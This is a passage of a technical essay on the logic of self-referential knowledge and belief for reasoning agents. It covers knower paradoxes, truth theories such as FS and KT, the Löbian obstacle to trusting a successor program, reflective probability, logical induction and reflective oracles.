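| 5 | Bβ | The agent can prove β, by line 4. |
| 6 | ¬True⌜β⌝ | from 3 and 5, since K is belief and truth together |

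Line 5 of Montague's proof would be Kβ. Here the step from a theorem to knowledge is invalid, and the agent may infer only that it believes the theorem. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent asserts β and denies that β is true, which is strange if the predicate is supposed to mean "is true". It also makes test sentence (3), "Some of my beliefs are false", provable even for an agent that has never made a mistake about a block, because β is always one of its false beliefs. The same happened in LP.

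Since belief is provability, it satisfies A4 and A6 but not A7, and the robot still cannot prove that it doesn't know where the striped block is. Perlis calls the theory static because the definition of provability lists the axioms a proof may use, so when the agent learns something new, B no longer describes what it believes.

### Rules in place of axioms

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard proposed a different theory of truth in 1987, now called FS. In FS, a negation is true exactly if the negated sentence is not, a conjunction is true exactly if both its parts are, and so on for the other connectives and the quantifiers. FS replaces Tarski's two-way principle with two rules. If φ is a theorem, the first rule allows inferring True⌜φ⌝, and if True⌜φ⌝ is a theorem, the second allows inferring φ.

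A rule is weaker than an axiom because it applies only to theorems, not to assumptions. If we assume the liar sentence ℓ, it follows that ℓ is not true. Tarski's principle would also give True⌜ℓ⌝, a contradiction. In FS, the step from ℓ to True⌜ℓ⌝ is invalid because ℓ is not a theorem. FS proves that exactly one of ℓ and ¬ℓ is true, but not which one.

*A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* builds a theory of knowledge, KT, on FS. It replaces A1 with the single sentence

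∀x(Kx → True(x)),

where x ranges over all sentences, including those about knowledge. It also has A4 as a single sentence and the rule that if φ is a theorem, every agent knows φ. So the agents know that whatever they know is true. This is close to A2, which the agents of Alexander and Pedersen had to give up.

The knower proof stops at its second line because the agent can infer True⌜β⌝ from Kβ, but not β. Since β ↔ ¬Kβ is a theorem, the agent can also infer from Kβ that "I know β" is not true. This would contradict Kβ under Tarski's principle, but it does not in KT. KT can neither prove nor refute β.

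The consistency proof for KT uses the revision theory of truth, in which the extension of True changes in rounds. In each round, True applies to the sentences that held in the round before, and K applies to those that held in the round before in every world the agent cannot rule out. Suppose that β starts out neither true nor known:

| Round | Kβ and True⌜β⌝ | β | Kβ → True⌜β⌝ | Kβ → β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
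| 0 | false | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | false | true | false |

Knowledge and truth are both one round behind, so they always match each other but do not always match β. The KT version of A1 therefore holds in every round, but Kβ → β fails in every second round.

This makes no difference for sentences about blocks. Roughly speaking, FS proves True⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for every sentence that would be allowed if each use of True had a level in Tarski's hierarchy. So if the agent in the truck knows that the tunnel is too low, KT lets it conclude that the tunnel is too low.

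KT does not allow A6 for every sentence. If the agent knew β, A6 would give it contradictory knowledge, as in Bolander's theorem. KT rules this out because whatever is known is true. KT with A6 therefore proves that the agent does not know β. This makes β a theorem, so by the rule for theorems the agent does know β, which is a contradiction.

The paper replaces A6 and A7 with versions that mention truth:

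- If the agent knows that φ is true, it knows that it knows φ.
- If the agent does not know that φ is true, it knows that it does not know φ.

Both weaker versions are consistent with KT. For a plain fact, knowing φ is equivalent to knowing that φ is true, so the robot has perfect introspection about the blocks. If it does not know that the striped block is on the white one, it knows that it does not know this. An agent that reads K as provability can never know that it does not know something. The weaker versions also suit an agent that does not know what a name refers to. Suppose the name s stands for the sentence 0 = 0, but the agent does not know this. It knows the sentence that s names, but it does not know that s is true, and need not know that it knows s.

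Each theorem of KT is known, but KT still cannot have the axiom "Everything KT proves is known". With that axiom, KT could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, because whatever is known is true and 0 = 1 is false. By Gödel's second theorem, KT would then be inconsistent. KT has such an axiom only for its basic theory of belief, which does not assume that beliefs are true.

KT also inherits a defect from FS. For some property, FS proves of each number separately that it has the property, but also proves that some number lacks it, so no interpretation with only the ordinary numbers can make all of FS true. If the base axioms are true, anything KT proves about numbers or blocks alone is still true, because any one proof uses only finitely many axioms and applications of the rules, and all of these hold for the ordinary numbers after enough rounds of revision. But an agent that uses KT to reason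 about unlimited repetitions of "it is true that" may reach conclusions that no ordinary number can satisfy.

### What the agent can say about itself

The table compares K as provability, Perlis's theory, and KT with revised versions of A6 and A7. When K is provability, knowing and believing are the same. In Perlis's theory, B is provability and K is true belief.

| Sentence | Provability | Perlis | KT |
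|---|---|---|---|
| (1) I do not know that the striped block is on the white block. | true but unprovable | true but unprovable | yes |
| (2) I know nothing about the striped block. | true but unprovable, for plain facts | true but unprovable, for plain facts | yes, for plain facts |
| (3) Some of my beliefs are false. | cannot be stated for all beliefs | always provable | yes, unless belief has perfect introspection |
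| (4) I have no contradictory beliefs. | true but unprovable | true but unprovable | yes, for knowledge |
| (5) Everything I know is true. | only for what it can prove | yes, as one sentence | yes, as one sentence |
| (6) I do not know this sentence. | true but unprovable | provable, but "not true" | neither provable nor refutable |

KT does best on (4). If an agent knew both φ and ¬φ, both would be true, but in FS a negation is true only if the sentence it negates is not true. KT therefore proves "I know no two contradictory sentences" for all sentences at once. The strong Kleene agent could not accept (4) in general, and Bolander's agent had to limit it to regular beliefs. KT's proof does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because KT cannot prove that the agent knows everything KT proves.

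For (3), we have to replace KT's knowledge predicate with a belief predicate and drop the axiom that beliefs are true. An agent can then believe that some of its beliefs are false, but not if its beliefs are consistent and it has perfect introspection. The same limit applies in the possible-worlds account.

### Does Hintikka's logic collapse?

Ahrenbach (2024) also advocates giving up A6, arguing in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that most standard logics of knowledge and belief are inconsistent for agents that can reflect on themselves. One of these is S4, the modal logic with A1, A4, A6 and necessitation, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed for knowledge.

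Ahrenbach's argument is that Löb's theorem does not depend on reading K as provability. It needs A4, A6, necessitation and, for each φ, a sentence ψ equivalent to Kψ → φ. From these one can derive

K(Kφ → φ) → Kφ.

In S4, Kφ → φ is an axiom, so by necessitation the agent knows it for every φ. The agent therefore knows every φ, including false ones, which contradicts A1.

The derivation is correct, but plain S4 has no sentence ψ of this kind, because K is an operator. All the principles of S4 hold in the model with a single possible world. Löb's theorem fails there because, when φ is false, the agent knows Kφ → φ but not φ.

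Ahrenbach anticipates this reply and answers that a logic without self-referential sentences does not suit agents like us, partly because common knowledge is itself self-referential. But the modal mu-calculus allows the positive self-reference in common knowledge and still excludes sentences like ψ, which refers to itself inside an if-clause. So we can have common knowledge without admitting the sentences that make S4 collapse.

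Ahrenbach's own logics also fail by the standard he sets. They drop A6 for both knowledge and belief, and one of them adds that an agent that believes φ does not believe that it does not know φ. But they keep A1 and necessitation for knowledge, which together produce a contradiction if the language has a knower sentence. Ahrenbach uses small possible-worlds models to show that Löb's theorem does not follow from his principles, but these models contain no self-referential sentences, and the same method gives the same result for S4.

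His broader point is still sound, and agrees with Perlis: S4 is safe only because of what its language leaves out.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that cannot know it is truthful also has trouble trusting another agent that reasons the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 for an agent that wants to replace its own program, and called it the Löbian obstacle.

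Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyze a simple agent design. The agent has a fallback plan, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests better actions. The agent does not trust this component, so each suggestion must come with a proof, in some theory S, that the action's expected result is at least as good as the fallback plan's. The agent takes the action if the proof is correct and otherwise follows the fallback plan.

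Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design, which accepts proofs in a theory S′. The agent would like to reason like this:

1. The successor will either follow its own fallback plan or do something that S′ proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever S′ proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback plan.
4. The successor's fallback plan is at least as good as mine.
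5. So installing the successor is at least as good as my fallback plan.

The agent can read the first step from the successor's code, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that it can prove the fourth. The second step is the difficult one. If S′ is the same theory as S, then S must contain the principle that whatever S proves is true, at least for statements about which action is better. By Löb's theorem, S then proves every such statement, including, for instance, that no possible action is worse than the successor's fallback plan.

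If S is instead standard set theory, which most mathematicians believe is consistent, the second step is missing. The agent can't approve any successor that relies on standard set theory, however safe the change is. The design treats leaving the program unchanged as a choice of successor too, so the agent can't justify even that this way.

The obstacle also prevents a mistake. Suppose the agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. If it trusts its future self's proofs, it can reason that its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory cannot trust its future self's proofs, so it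 cannot justify waiting and presses the button at once.

One partial remedy is for each agent to approve only successors that use a weaker theory than its own. Let S₀ be standard set theory, and let each later theory add the principle that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent using S₇ can approve a successor using S₆, which can approve one using S₅, and so on. After seven replacements, the successor uses S₀ and can approve no further one in this way. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more replacements, but still only finitely many, and each successor can prove less than the agent it replaces.

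A better remedy limits which of its successor's proofs the agent trusts. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths. An agent using one theory can trust a successor using the next, so agents can keep replacing themselves forever. But the agent trusts only proofs of statements of the form "for every number n, ψ(n)", where a computer can check ψ(n) for each n. An example is "At no time n has the agent destroyed the world", if a computer can calculate what happens up to any given time. "Somebody will press the button at some time" does not have this form, so the agent cannot put off pressing the button by trusting its successor's proof that somebody will.

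Comparisons of expected results do not have this form either, but Fallenstein and Soares rewrite them so that they do. The agent adds up the results at successive times, giving later ones less weight so that the total remaining weight approaches zero. It can then compare the two plans up to any finite time and allow for the most that later results could contribute. This works only if a program can calculate the results and weights. An agent can therefore trust an unlimited line of successors to keep within checkable limits, but it cannot trust everything they prove.

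The Gödel machine, a related design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, has a further difficulty. This program rewrites itself only if it can prove that rewriting is better than continuing as it is. Continuing means relying on its current proof system, which it cannot prove consistent. If the system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so the machine might by luck approve the best possible action. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any particular rewrite is better than continuing.

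These results concern agents that demand proofs, and few agents can prove much about the physical world. Fallenstein and Soares still expect the results to matter, because an agent that wants to be very sure about a successor's code will probably use formal proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

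## Degrees of belief in place of knowledge

The agents so far either know a sentence or do not. An agent can instead give each sentence a probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly it believes the sentence. The diagonal lemma still produces sentences about the agent's own probabilities, but the agent can keep all these sentences and classical logic if it gives up exact knowledge of its probabilities.

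### Knowing a probability almost exactly

Let p(φ) be the probability that the agent actually gives to φ, and let Pr(φ) be the expression in the agent's language that should stand for this number. Like K, Pr applies to the code of φ. The agent's beliefs about Pr(φ) may not match p(φ). In an example from *Walkthrough of definability of truth*, an agent gives φ probability 1 but gives probability 0 to the claim that Pr(φ) = 1.

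The agent's probabilities should also be coherent, meaning that we can assign a weight to each way the world might be so that the weights add up to 1 and p(φ) is the total weight of the ways in which φ holds. If the robot gives weight 0.3 to the world with the striped block on the white one and 0.7 to the world with it on the floor, then p(On(striped, white)) = 0.3. Laws of logic have probability 1, and contradictions have probability 0. An agent is certain of a sentence if it gives that sentence probability 1.

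In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a principle to connect p and Pr:

If a < p(φ) < b, then p(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

It covers every sentence φ, including sentences about Pr, and all fractions a and b. The robot is therefore certain that its probability for On(striped, white) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3.

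To see why the principle stops short of exact knowledge, let η be a sentence that amounts to "My probability for this sentence is below one half":

η ↔ Pr(η) < ½.

The agent is certain of this equivalence, so p(η) must equal the probability it gives to Pr(η) < ½.

| Suppose p(η) is | The agent is then certain that | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 < Pr(η) < 0.4 | It is certain of η, so p(η) = 1, a contradiction. |
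| 0.7 | 0.6 < Pr(η) < 0.8 | It is certain of ¬η, so p(η) = 0, a contradiction. |
| 0.5 | 0.499 < Pr(η) < 0.501 | η may be true or false, so there is no contradiction. |

Every value below one half fails in the same way as 0.3, because some interval around it ends before one half, and every value above one half fails like 0.7. The only remaining value is one half, where the agent cannot be certain which side of one half its probability lies on and gives probability ½ to each side. If it were certain that the value is below one half, p(η) would be 1, and if it were certain that the value is not, p(η) would be 0.

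An observer who sees that p(η) is exactly one half knows that η is false, because η is true only if p(η) is below one half. The agent cannot draw this conclusion, just as Mr X cannot know what Mr Y knows.

The intervals must be open, meaning they exclude their endpoints. With closed intervals, a and b could both be ½. The agent would then be certain that Pr(η) = ½, and therefore that η is false, so p(η) would be 0.

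### The principles of knowledge for certainty

We can now read "the agent knows φ" as "the agent is certain of φ". The knower sentence becomes β ↔ Pr(β) < 1, or "I am not certain of this sentence". If p(β) were below 1, the agent would be certain that Pr(β) < 1 and therefore certain of β, which is a contradiction. So p(β) must be 1, and the agent is certain both of β and that it is not certain of β. This second belief is false, but the error is smaller than any positive fraction, because the agent is also certain that Pr(β) is above 0.999 and above every other fraction less than 1.

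With this reading, we can check the principles of knowledge one by one:

| Principle | Holds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | no | The agent is certain of β, but β is false. |
| A2 | yes | If p(φ) = 1, the agent is certain of φ. If p(φ) < 1, it is certain that Pr(φ) < 1. In both cases it is certain of "if Pr(φ) = 1, then φ". |
| A3, A4, A5 | yes | They follow from coherence, if the agent is certain of basic arithmetic. |
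| A6 | almost | If p(φ) = 1, the agent is certain that Pr(φ) > 0.999 and so on, but not always that Pr(φ) = 1. |
| A7 | yes | If p(φ) < 1, some fraction lies between p(φ) and 1, and the agent is certain that Pr(φ) is below it. |

Thomason proved that A2 to A6 are inconsistent, and Bolander proved the same for A3 to A7. Both proofs apply A6 to β, but here it fails for β, though only by an infinitely small amount. The robot loses very little and, unlike an agent that treats knowledge as provability, can be certain that it is not certain where the striped block is.

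Christiano and his colleagues compare their approach with Kripke's in an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). They object that Kripke's theory puts no bound on how many sentences lack a truth value, and that many sentences useful to an agent concerned with self-reference would lack one. A probability between 0 and 1 gives the agent more information than a missing value, and an agent has to treat most statements about the world as uncertain anyway.

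### Why such probabilities exist

The principle is circular, since p has to assign probability 1 to facts about p itself. To prove that some p satisfies it, Christiano and his colleagues start with any coherent assignment p and list everything the principle requires an agent with those probabilities to be certain of, such as 0.29 < Pr(φ) < 0.31. They then collect all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything on the list. The proof is complete if some p belongs to its own collection.

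Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a p exists under certain conditions. Each collection must contain at least one assignment and every weighted average of its members. If assignments p₁, p₂, … approach p, and q₁, q₂, … approach q, with each qₙ in the collection of pₙ, then q must also be in the collection of p.

This last condition again depends on the intervals being open. If p(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does pₙ(φ) from some n on. The later qₙ therefore assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(φ) lies between a and b, and so does q. With a closed interval, p(φ) could be an end point while every pₙ(φ) lies outside.

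The theorem shows that a suitable p exists, but no program could calculate it. A coherent agent that is certain of its axioms gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence it can refute, and no program can separate these two groups for a theory with arithmetic. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* reports a result, obtained with Sam Eisenstat, that some assignments satisfying the principle are limit-computable. This means that a program can keep revising its estimate for each sentence so that the estimates approach the right value, but it can't determine when an estimate is close enough to use.

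### What the agent cannot know about its probabilities

The principle holds for the agent, but the agent cannot be certain that it does. If it were certain of the principle and of its own coherence, it could follow the argument about η and conclude that Pr(η) is exactly ½, and hence that η is false. Then p(η) would be 0 instead of ½.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that an agent that satisfies the principle must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. The agent therefore can't give the principle a small probability and then become more confident of it by conditioning, that is, by asking what else would be true if the principle held. It can still be certain that it is coherent. Another kind of agent can be certain of both its coherence and the principle, but then the principle doesn't actually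 hold for it.

A second difficulty is that an agent can be certain of every instance of a general statement about itself and still doubt the general statement. For each number n, the agent is certain that Pr(η) is within 1/n of ½. If Pr(η) is that close for every n, it is exactly ½, and η is false. So the agent cannot give "For every n, Pr(η) is within 1/n of ½" more than the ½ it gives ¬η. Its probabilities therefore violate countable additivity, which requires the probability that every number has a property to be the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers have it.

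Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, examine what happens if a designer turns such rules into axioms that the agent accepts. Their basic theory contains the ordinary laws of probability for finitely many sentences and the rule that every theorem has probability 1. The theory is consistent and has an interpretation with only the ordinary natural numbers. Adding countable additivity leaves it consistent but rules out such an interpretation, as with the truth theory FS. Cieśliński and colleagues consider the lack of such an interpretation almost as bad as a contradiction.

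Adding A6 or A7 for certainty makes their basic theory inconsistent. For A6, the proof follows the one for the knowledge theory KT. The theory proves β, so β has probability 1, which contradicts β. As in Montague's proof, the inconsistency arises because the agent is certain of a principle about itself. A7 can hold for Christiano's agent because the agent does not have to be certain of it in general.

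Cieśliński and colleagues suggest that a designer might avoid some of these limits by giving probabilities only to grounded sentences. This would return to the remedy of withholding, since ungrounded sentences would get no probability.

Probabilities alone also do not make it safe to trust a successor. According to Fallenstein and Soares, Christiano's system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

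### A market in sentences

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes probabilities that a program can calculate and that must be coherent only in the long run, not at every moment. The agent is also not logically omniscient, because it may be unsure of a theorem until it has thought for long enough.

Their method treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.3 corresponds to a price of 30 cents. Each day the agent announces prices, traders buy and sell at those prices, and a theorem prover adds a few proved sentences to its list. A trader is a program whose running time on day n is at most some power of n, and its orders must change continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while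 its possible losses stay bounded. An agent that no trader exploits is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be one.

The requirement forces the agent to learn patterns. Suppose a simple program lists one theorem per day, each with a very long proof. If the agent kept pricing each theorem at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and profit when the proofs arrived. The price of the day's theorem must therefore approach one dollar, even if its proof appears much later.

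The same reasoning applies to facts about the agent's own prices. Let pₙ(φ) be its probability for φ on day n, and take any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and intervals that a program can generate quickly. The theorem on self-knowledge has two halves:

- If pₙ(φₙ) lies inside the day's interval by at least a small margin, the agent is nearly certain on day n that it lies inside.
- If pₙ(φₙ) lies outside by at least that margin, the agent is nearly certain that it does not lie inside.

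The margin and the remaining uncertainty both shrink to zero as n grows. This is an approximate version of Christiano's principle, and it also leaves the agent unsure near the endpoints.

For a fraction q between 0 and 1, let χₙ be a self-referential sentence that amounts to "On day n, my probability for this sentence is below q". By the theorem on resistance to paradox, pₙ(χₙ), the probability assigned to χₙ on day n, approaches q as n grows.

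Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a brain scanner. A friend who can use it to measure your beliefs precisely asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you assign 60% then, the claim is true and your probability was too low, while if you assign 95%, the claim is false and your probability was too high. Your belief therefore moves towards 80%, until you cannot tell which side of 80% it will be on when scanned.

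Prices show why the agent should then expect the claim to be true about 80% of the time. Suppose the friend repeats the question every day and the price always stays within a tiny fraction of a cent of 80 cents:

| The price at 10 o'clock | The claim is | A buyer | A seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| just below 80 cents | true | gains 20 cents | loses 20 cents |
| just above 80 cents | false | loses 80 cents | gains 80 cents |

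A trader could get rich by buying every day if the price were always just below 80 cents, or by selling every day if it were always just above. Both strategies break even if the price is just below 80 cents on four days out of five and just above on the fifth, because four gains of 20 cents cancel one loss of 80 cents. A trader could still profit by buying below 80 cents and selling above, but its trades must vary continuously with the price, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling.

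### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor also has a form of self-trust that Löb's theorem does not rule out. Roughly, if it learned that it will later give φ a probability above q, it would now give φ a probability of at least q. This cannot hold exactly, however. Let ξ be the sentence "My later probability for this sentence is below q". If the agent learned that its later probability for ξ is above q, it would know that ξ is false, so it should not give ξ a probability of at least q. The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues therefore lets the agent use its later probabilities only with limited precision, so that it can't tell a value just above q from one just below.

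Many philosophers have accepted the exact rule for present beliefs: given that my probability for φ is a, my probability for φ should be a. Bas van Fraassen called it uncontroversial. Cieśliński and colleagues show that it contradicts their basic theory. The condition Pr(β) = 1 is equivalent to ¬β, so the probability of β given that condition is 0, while the rule makes it 1. This conflict can be avoided only if the condition has probability 0. But then β has probability 1, so Pr(β) = 1 is a theorem and must itself have probability 1.

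A logical inductor also comes to trust its theorem prover. If the prover's axioms are consistent, the agent becomes nearly certain that the prover will find no contradiction within a million steps, or any other number of steps a program can calculate. It never becomes certain that the prover will find none at all, because its probabilities approach 1 only for provable sentences, and by Gödel's second theorem the axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

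All these guarantees concern the long run, not any particular day. The agent can lose only a limited amount on the prices it sets over finitely many days, so a program that gave 0 = 1 a probability of 0.99 for its first million days and then behaved well would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast the beliefs improve are poor and that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently. The guarantees fall short of what Bolander wanted because the agent may hold absurd beliefs on any given day, though not forever.

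### Reflective oracles

Both methods make the agent uncertain exactly where a definite answer would be wrong. Reflective oracles apply this idea to questions about programs. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. The programs here can toss coins and query the oracle with questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than q?", where M may itself consult the oracle. If M always returns 0 or 1, the oracle answers yes when the probability is greater than q and no when it is smaller. When the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

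Consider a program D that checks whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Chance of a yes | Chance that D returns 1 | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always no |
| 1 | 0 | always no |

Only a chance of one half satisfies the rules. An oracle that always gave a definite answer would be wrong about D, but one that answers randomly can avoid this error. As with Christiano's principle, a fixed-point theorem shows that some oracle follows the rules for all programs at once.

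D and the oracle are like two players who each show heads or tails, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither has a best fixed choice, but if both toss their coins, they are in equilibrium because neither can do better by changing. Agents that use a reflective oracle to predict each other and choose their best actions also reach an equilibrium. Fallenstein explains that if a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. These agents defect against copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while FairBot cooperates with its copies, so accurate predictions do not provide the cooperation that FairBot achieves through Löb's theorem.

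The oracle covers fewer questions than Christiano's principle because it only predicts what programs return. An agent cannot directly ask it about an arbitrary general statement, such as "I have no contradictory beliefs". No program can be a full reflective oracle, so a real agent would need an approximation.

### Giving up coherence instead

The argument about η assumes that the agent's probabilities are coherent and that the agent knows them exactly. Christiano and his colleagues drop the assumption of exact knowledge. The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that it may be rational to have incoherent probabilities.

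One of Caie's arguments concerns accuracy. We can measure the inaccuracy of a probability by its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and add up the results for η and ¬η:

| p(η) | p(¬η) | η is | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | false | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

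Among coherent agents, the one with p(η) = ½ does best, but an incoherent agent with the same p(η) that is also certain of ¬η does better. The usual argument for coherence is that a bookmaker can make an incoherent agent lose money whatever happens. That argument has little force here, because a bookmaker who can see that p(η) = ½ knows that η is false and can sell either agent a 50-cent bet on η that will never pay.

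Caie's argument depends on judging a belief partly by its effect on the truth of what the agent believes. The agent that assigns η a probability of one half does well partly because that probability makes η false. Considering such effects is a reasonable way to choose an action, but it is less clear that an agent should choose its beliefs this way. The incoherent agent also cannot use the laws of probability to combine η with other sentences, and a designer would have to specify how far the incoherence extends.

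Catrin Campbell-Moore has developed two other remedies, both of which extend theories of truth to probability. *How to express self-referential probability* applies Kripke's stages to weighted possible worlds. Some sentences then never get a definite probability. The agent can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1, and can't rule out either endpoint. This avoids arbitrary numbers, but it brings back the gaps that Christiano and his colleagues wanted to avoid, and such bounds give no guidance to an agent that has to bet or act.

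Her other remedy keeps definite probabilities. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb 2018) lets the probability of a sentence reflect how often it holds as the extension of True changes from round to round. The liar sentence holds in every other round, so one half is a natural value for it. The construction can also make the probability of φ equal to the probability that φ is true, a weaker substitute for Tarski's principle T. But these probabilities describe how a sentence behaves under revision, not how strongly a particular agent believes it.

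### What the agent can say about itself

For the six test sentences, the designer has to decide whether "know" and "believe" mean being certain or only being confident, say with a probability above 0.95. The choice matters most for (2) and (3). Suppose the striped block is equally likely to be in any of 30 places. For each place, the robot gives probability 29/30, about 0.97, to the claim that the block is not there. It is then confident of 30 claims about the block, so "I know nothing about the striped block" is false if knowing means being confident, but true if it means being certain.

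For (3) the advantage is reversed. The robot is confident of each of the 30 claims but certain that one of them is false, because the block is somewhere. So it can coherently believe "Some of my beliefs are false", as the author did in her preface. An agent whose beliefs are all certainties cannot coherently believe this about any finite list of them, because coherence requires it to be certain that they are all true together. The robot can because confidence violates A4, so a conclusion that needs many premises may be very unlikely even when the robot is confident of each one.

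In the table, "belief" in (3) means confident belief. In the other entries for Christiano's principle, "know" and "believe" mean being certain, except in (6), which allows any threshold. A logical inductor is at best nearly certain, and only after enough time.

| Sentence | Christiano's principle | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| (1) I do not know that the striped block is on the white block. | certain | nearly certain |
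| (2) I know nothing about the striped block. | certain, for a finite list of plain facts | nearly certain, for a finite list of plain facts |
| (3) Some of my beliefs are false. | certain or likely, for a finite list | nearly certain or likely, for a finite list |
| (4) I have no contradictory beliefs. | can be certain, as one sentence | true in the limit, but not on every day |
| (5) Everything I know is true. | certain of each instance | approximate trust in its later beliefs |
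| (6) I do not know this sentence. | probability equal to the threshold | probability approaching the threshold |

The lists in (2) and (3) have to be finite for different reasons. In (2), the agent is certain of every instance, but without countable additivity it need not be certain of a statement about infinitely many sentences. In (3), the agent can write "not all of these hold" without a truth predicate because the list is finite. To say the same of all its beliefs at once, or to state (5) as a single sentence, it would need the predicate True, and Tarski's theorem applies to that predicate whatever probabilities the agent assigns.
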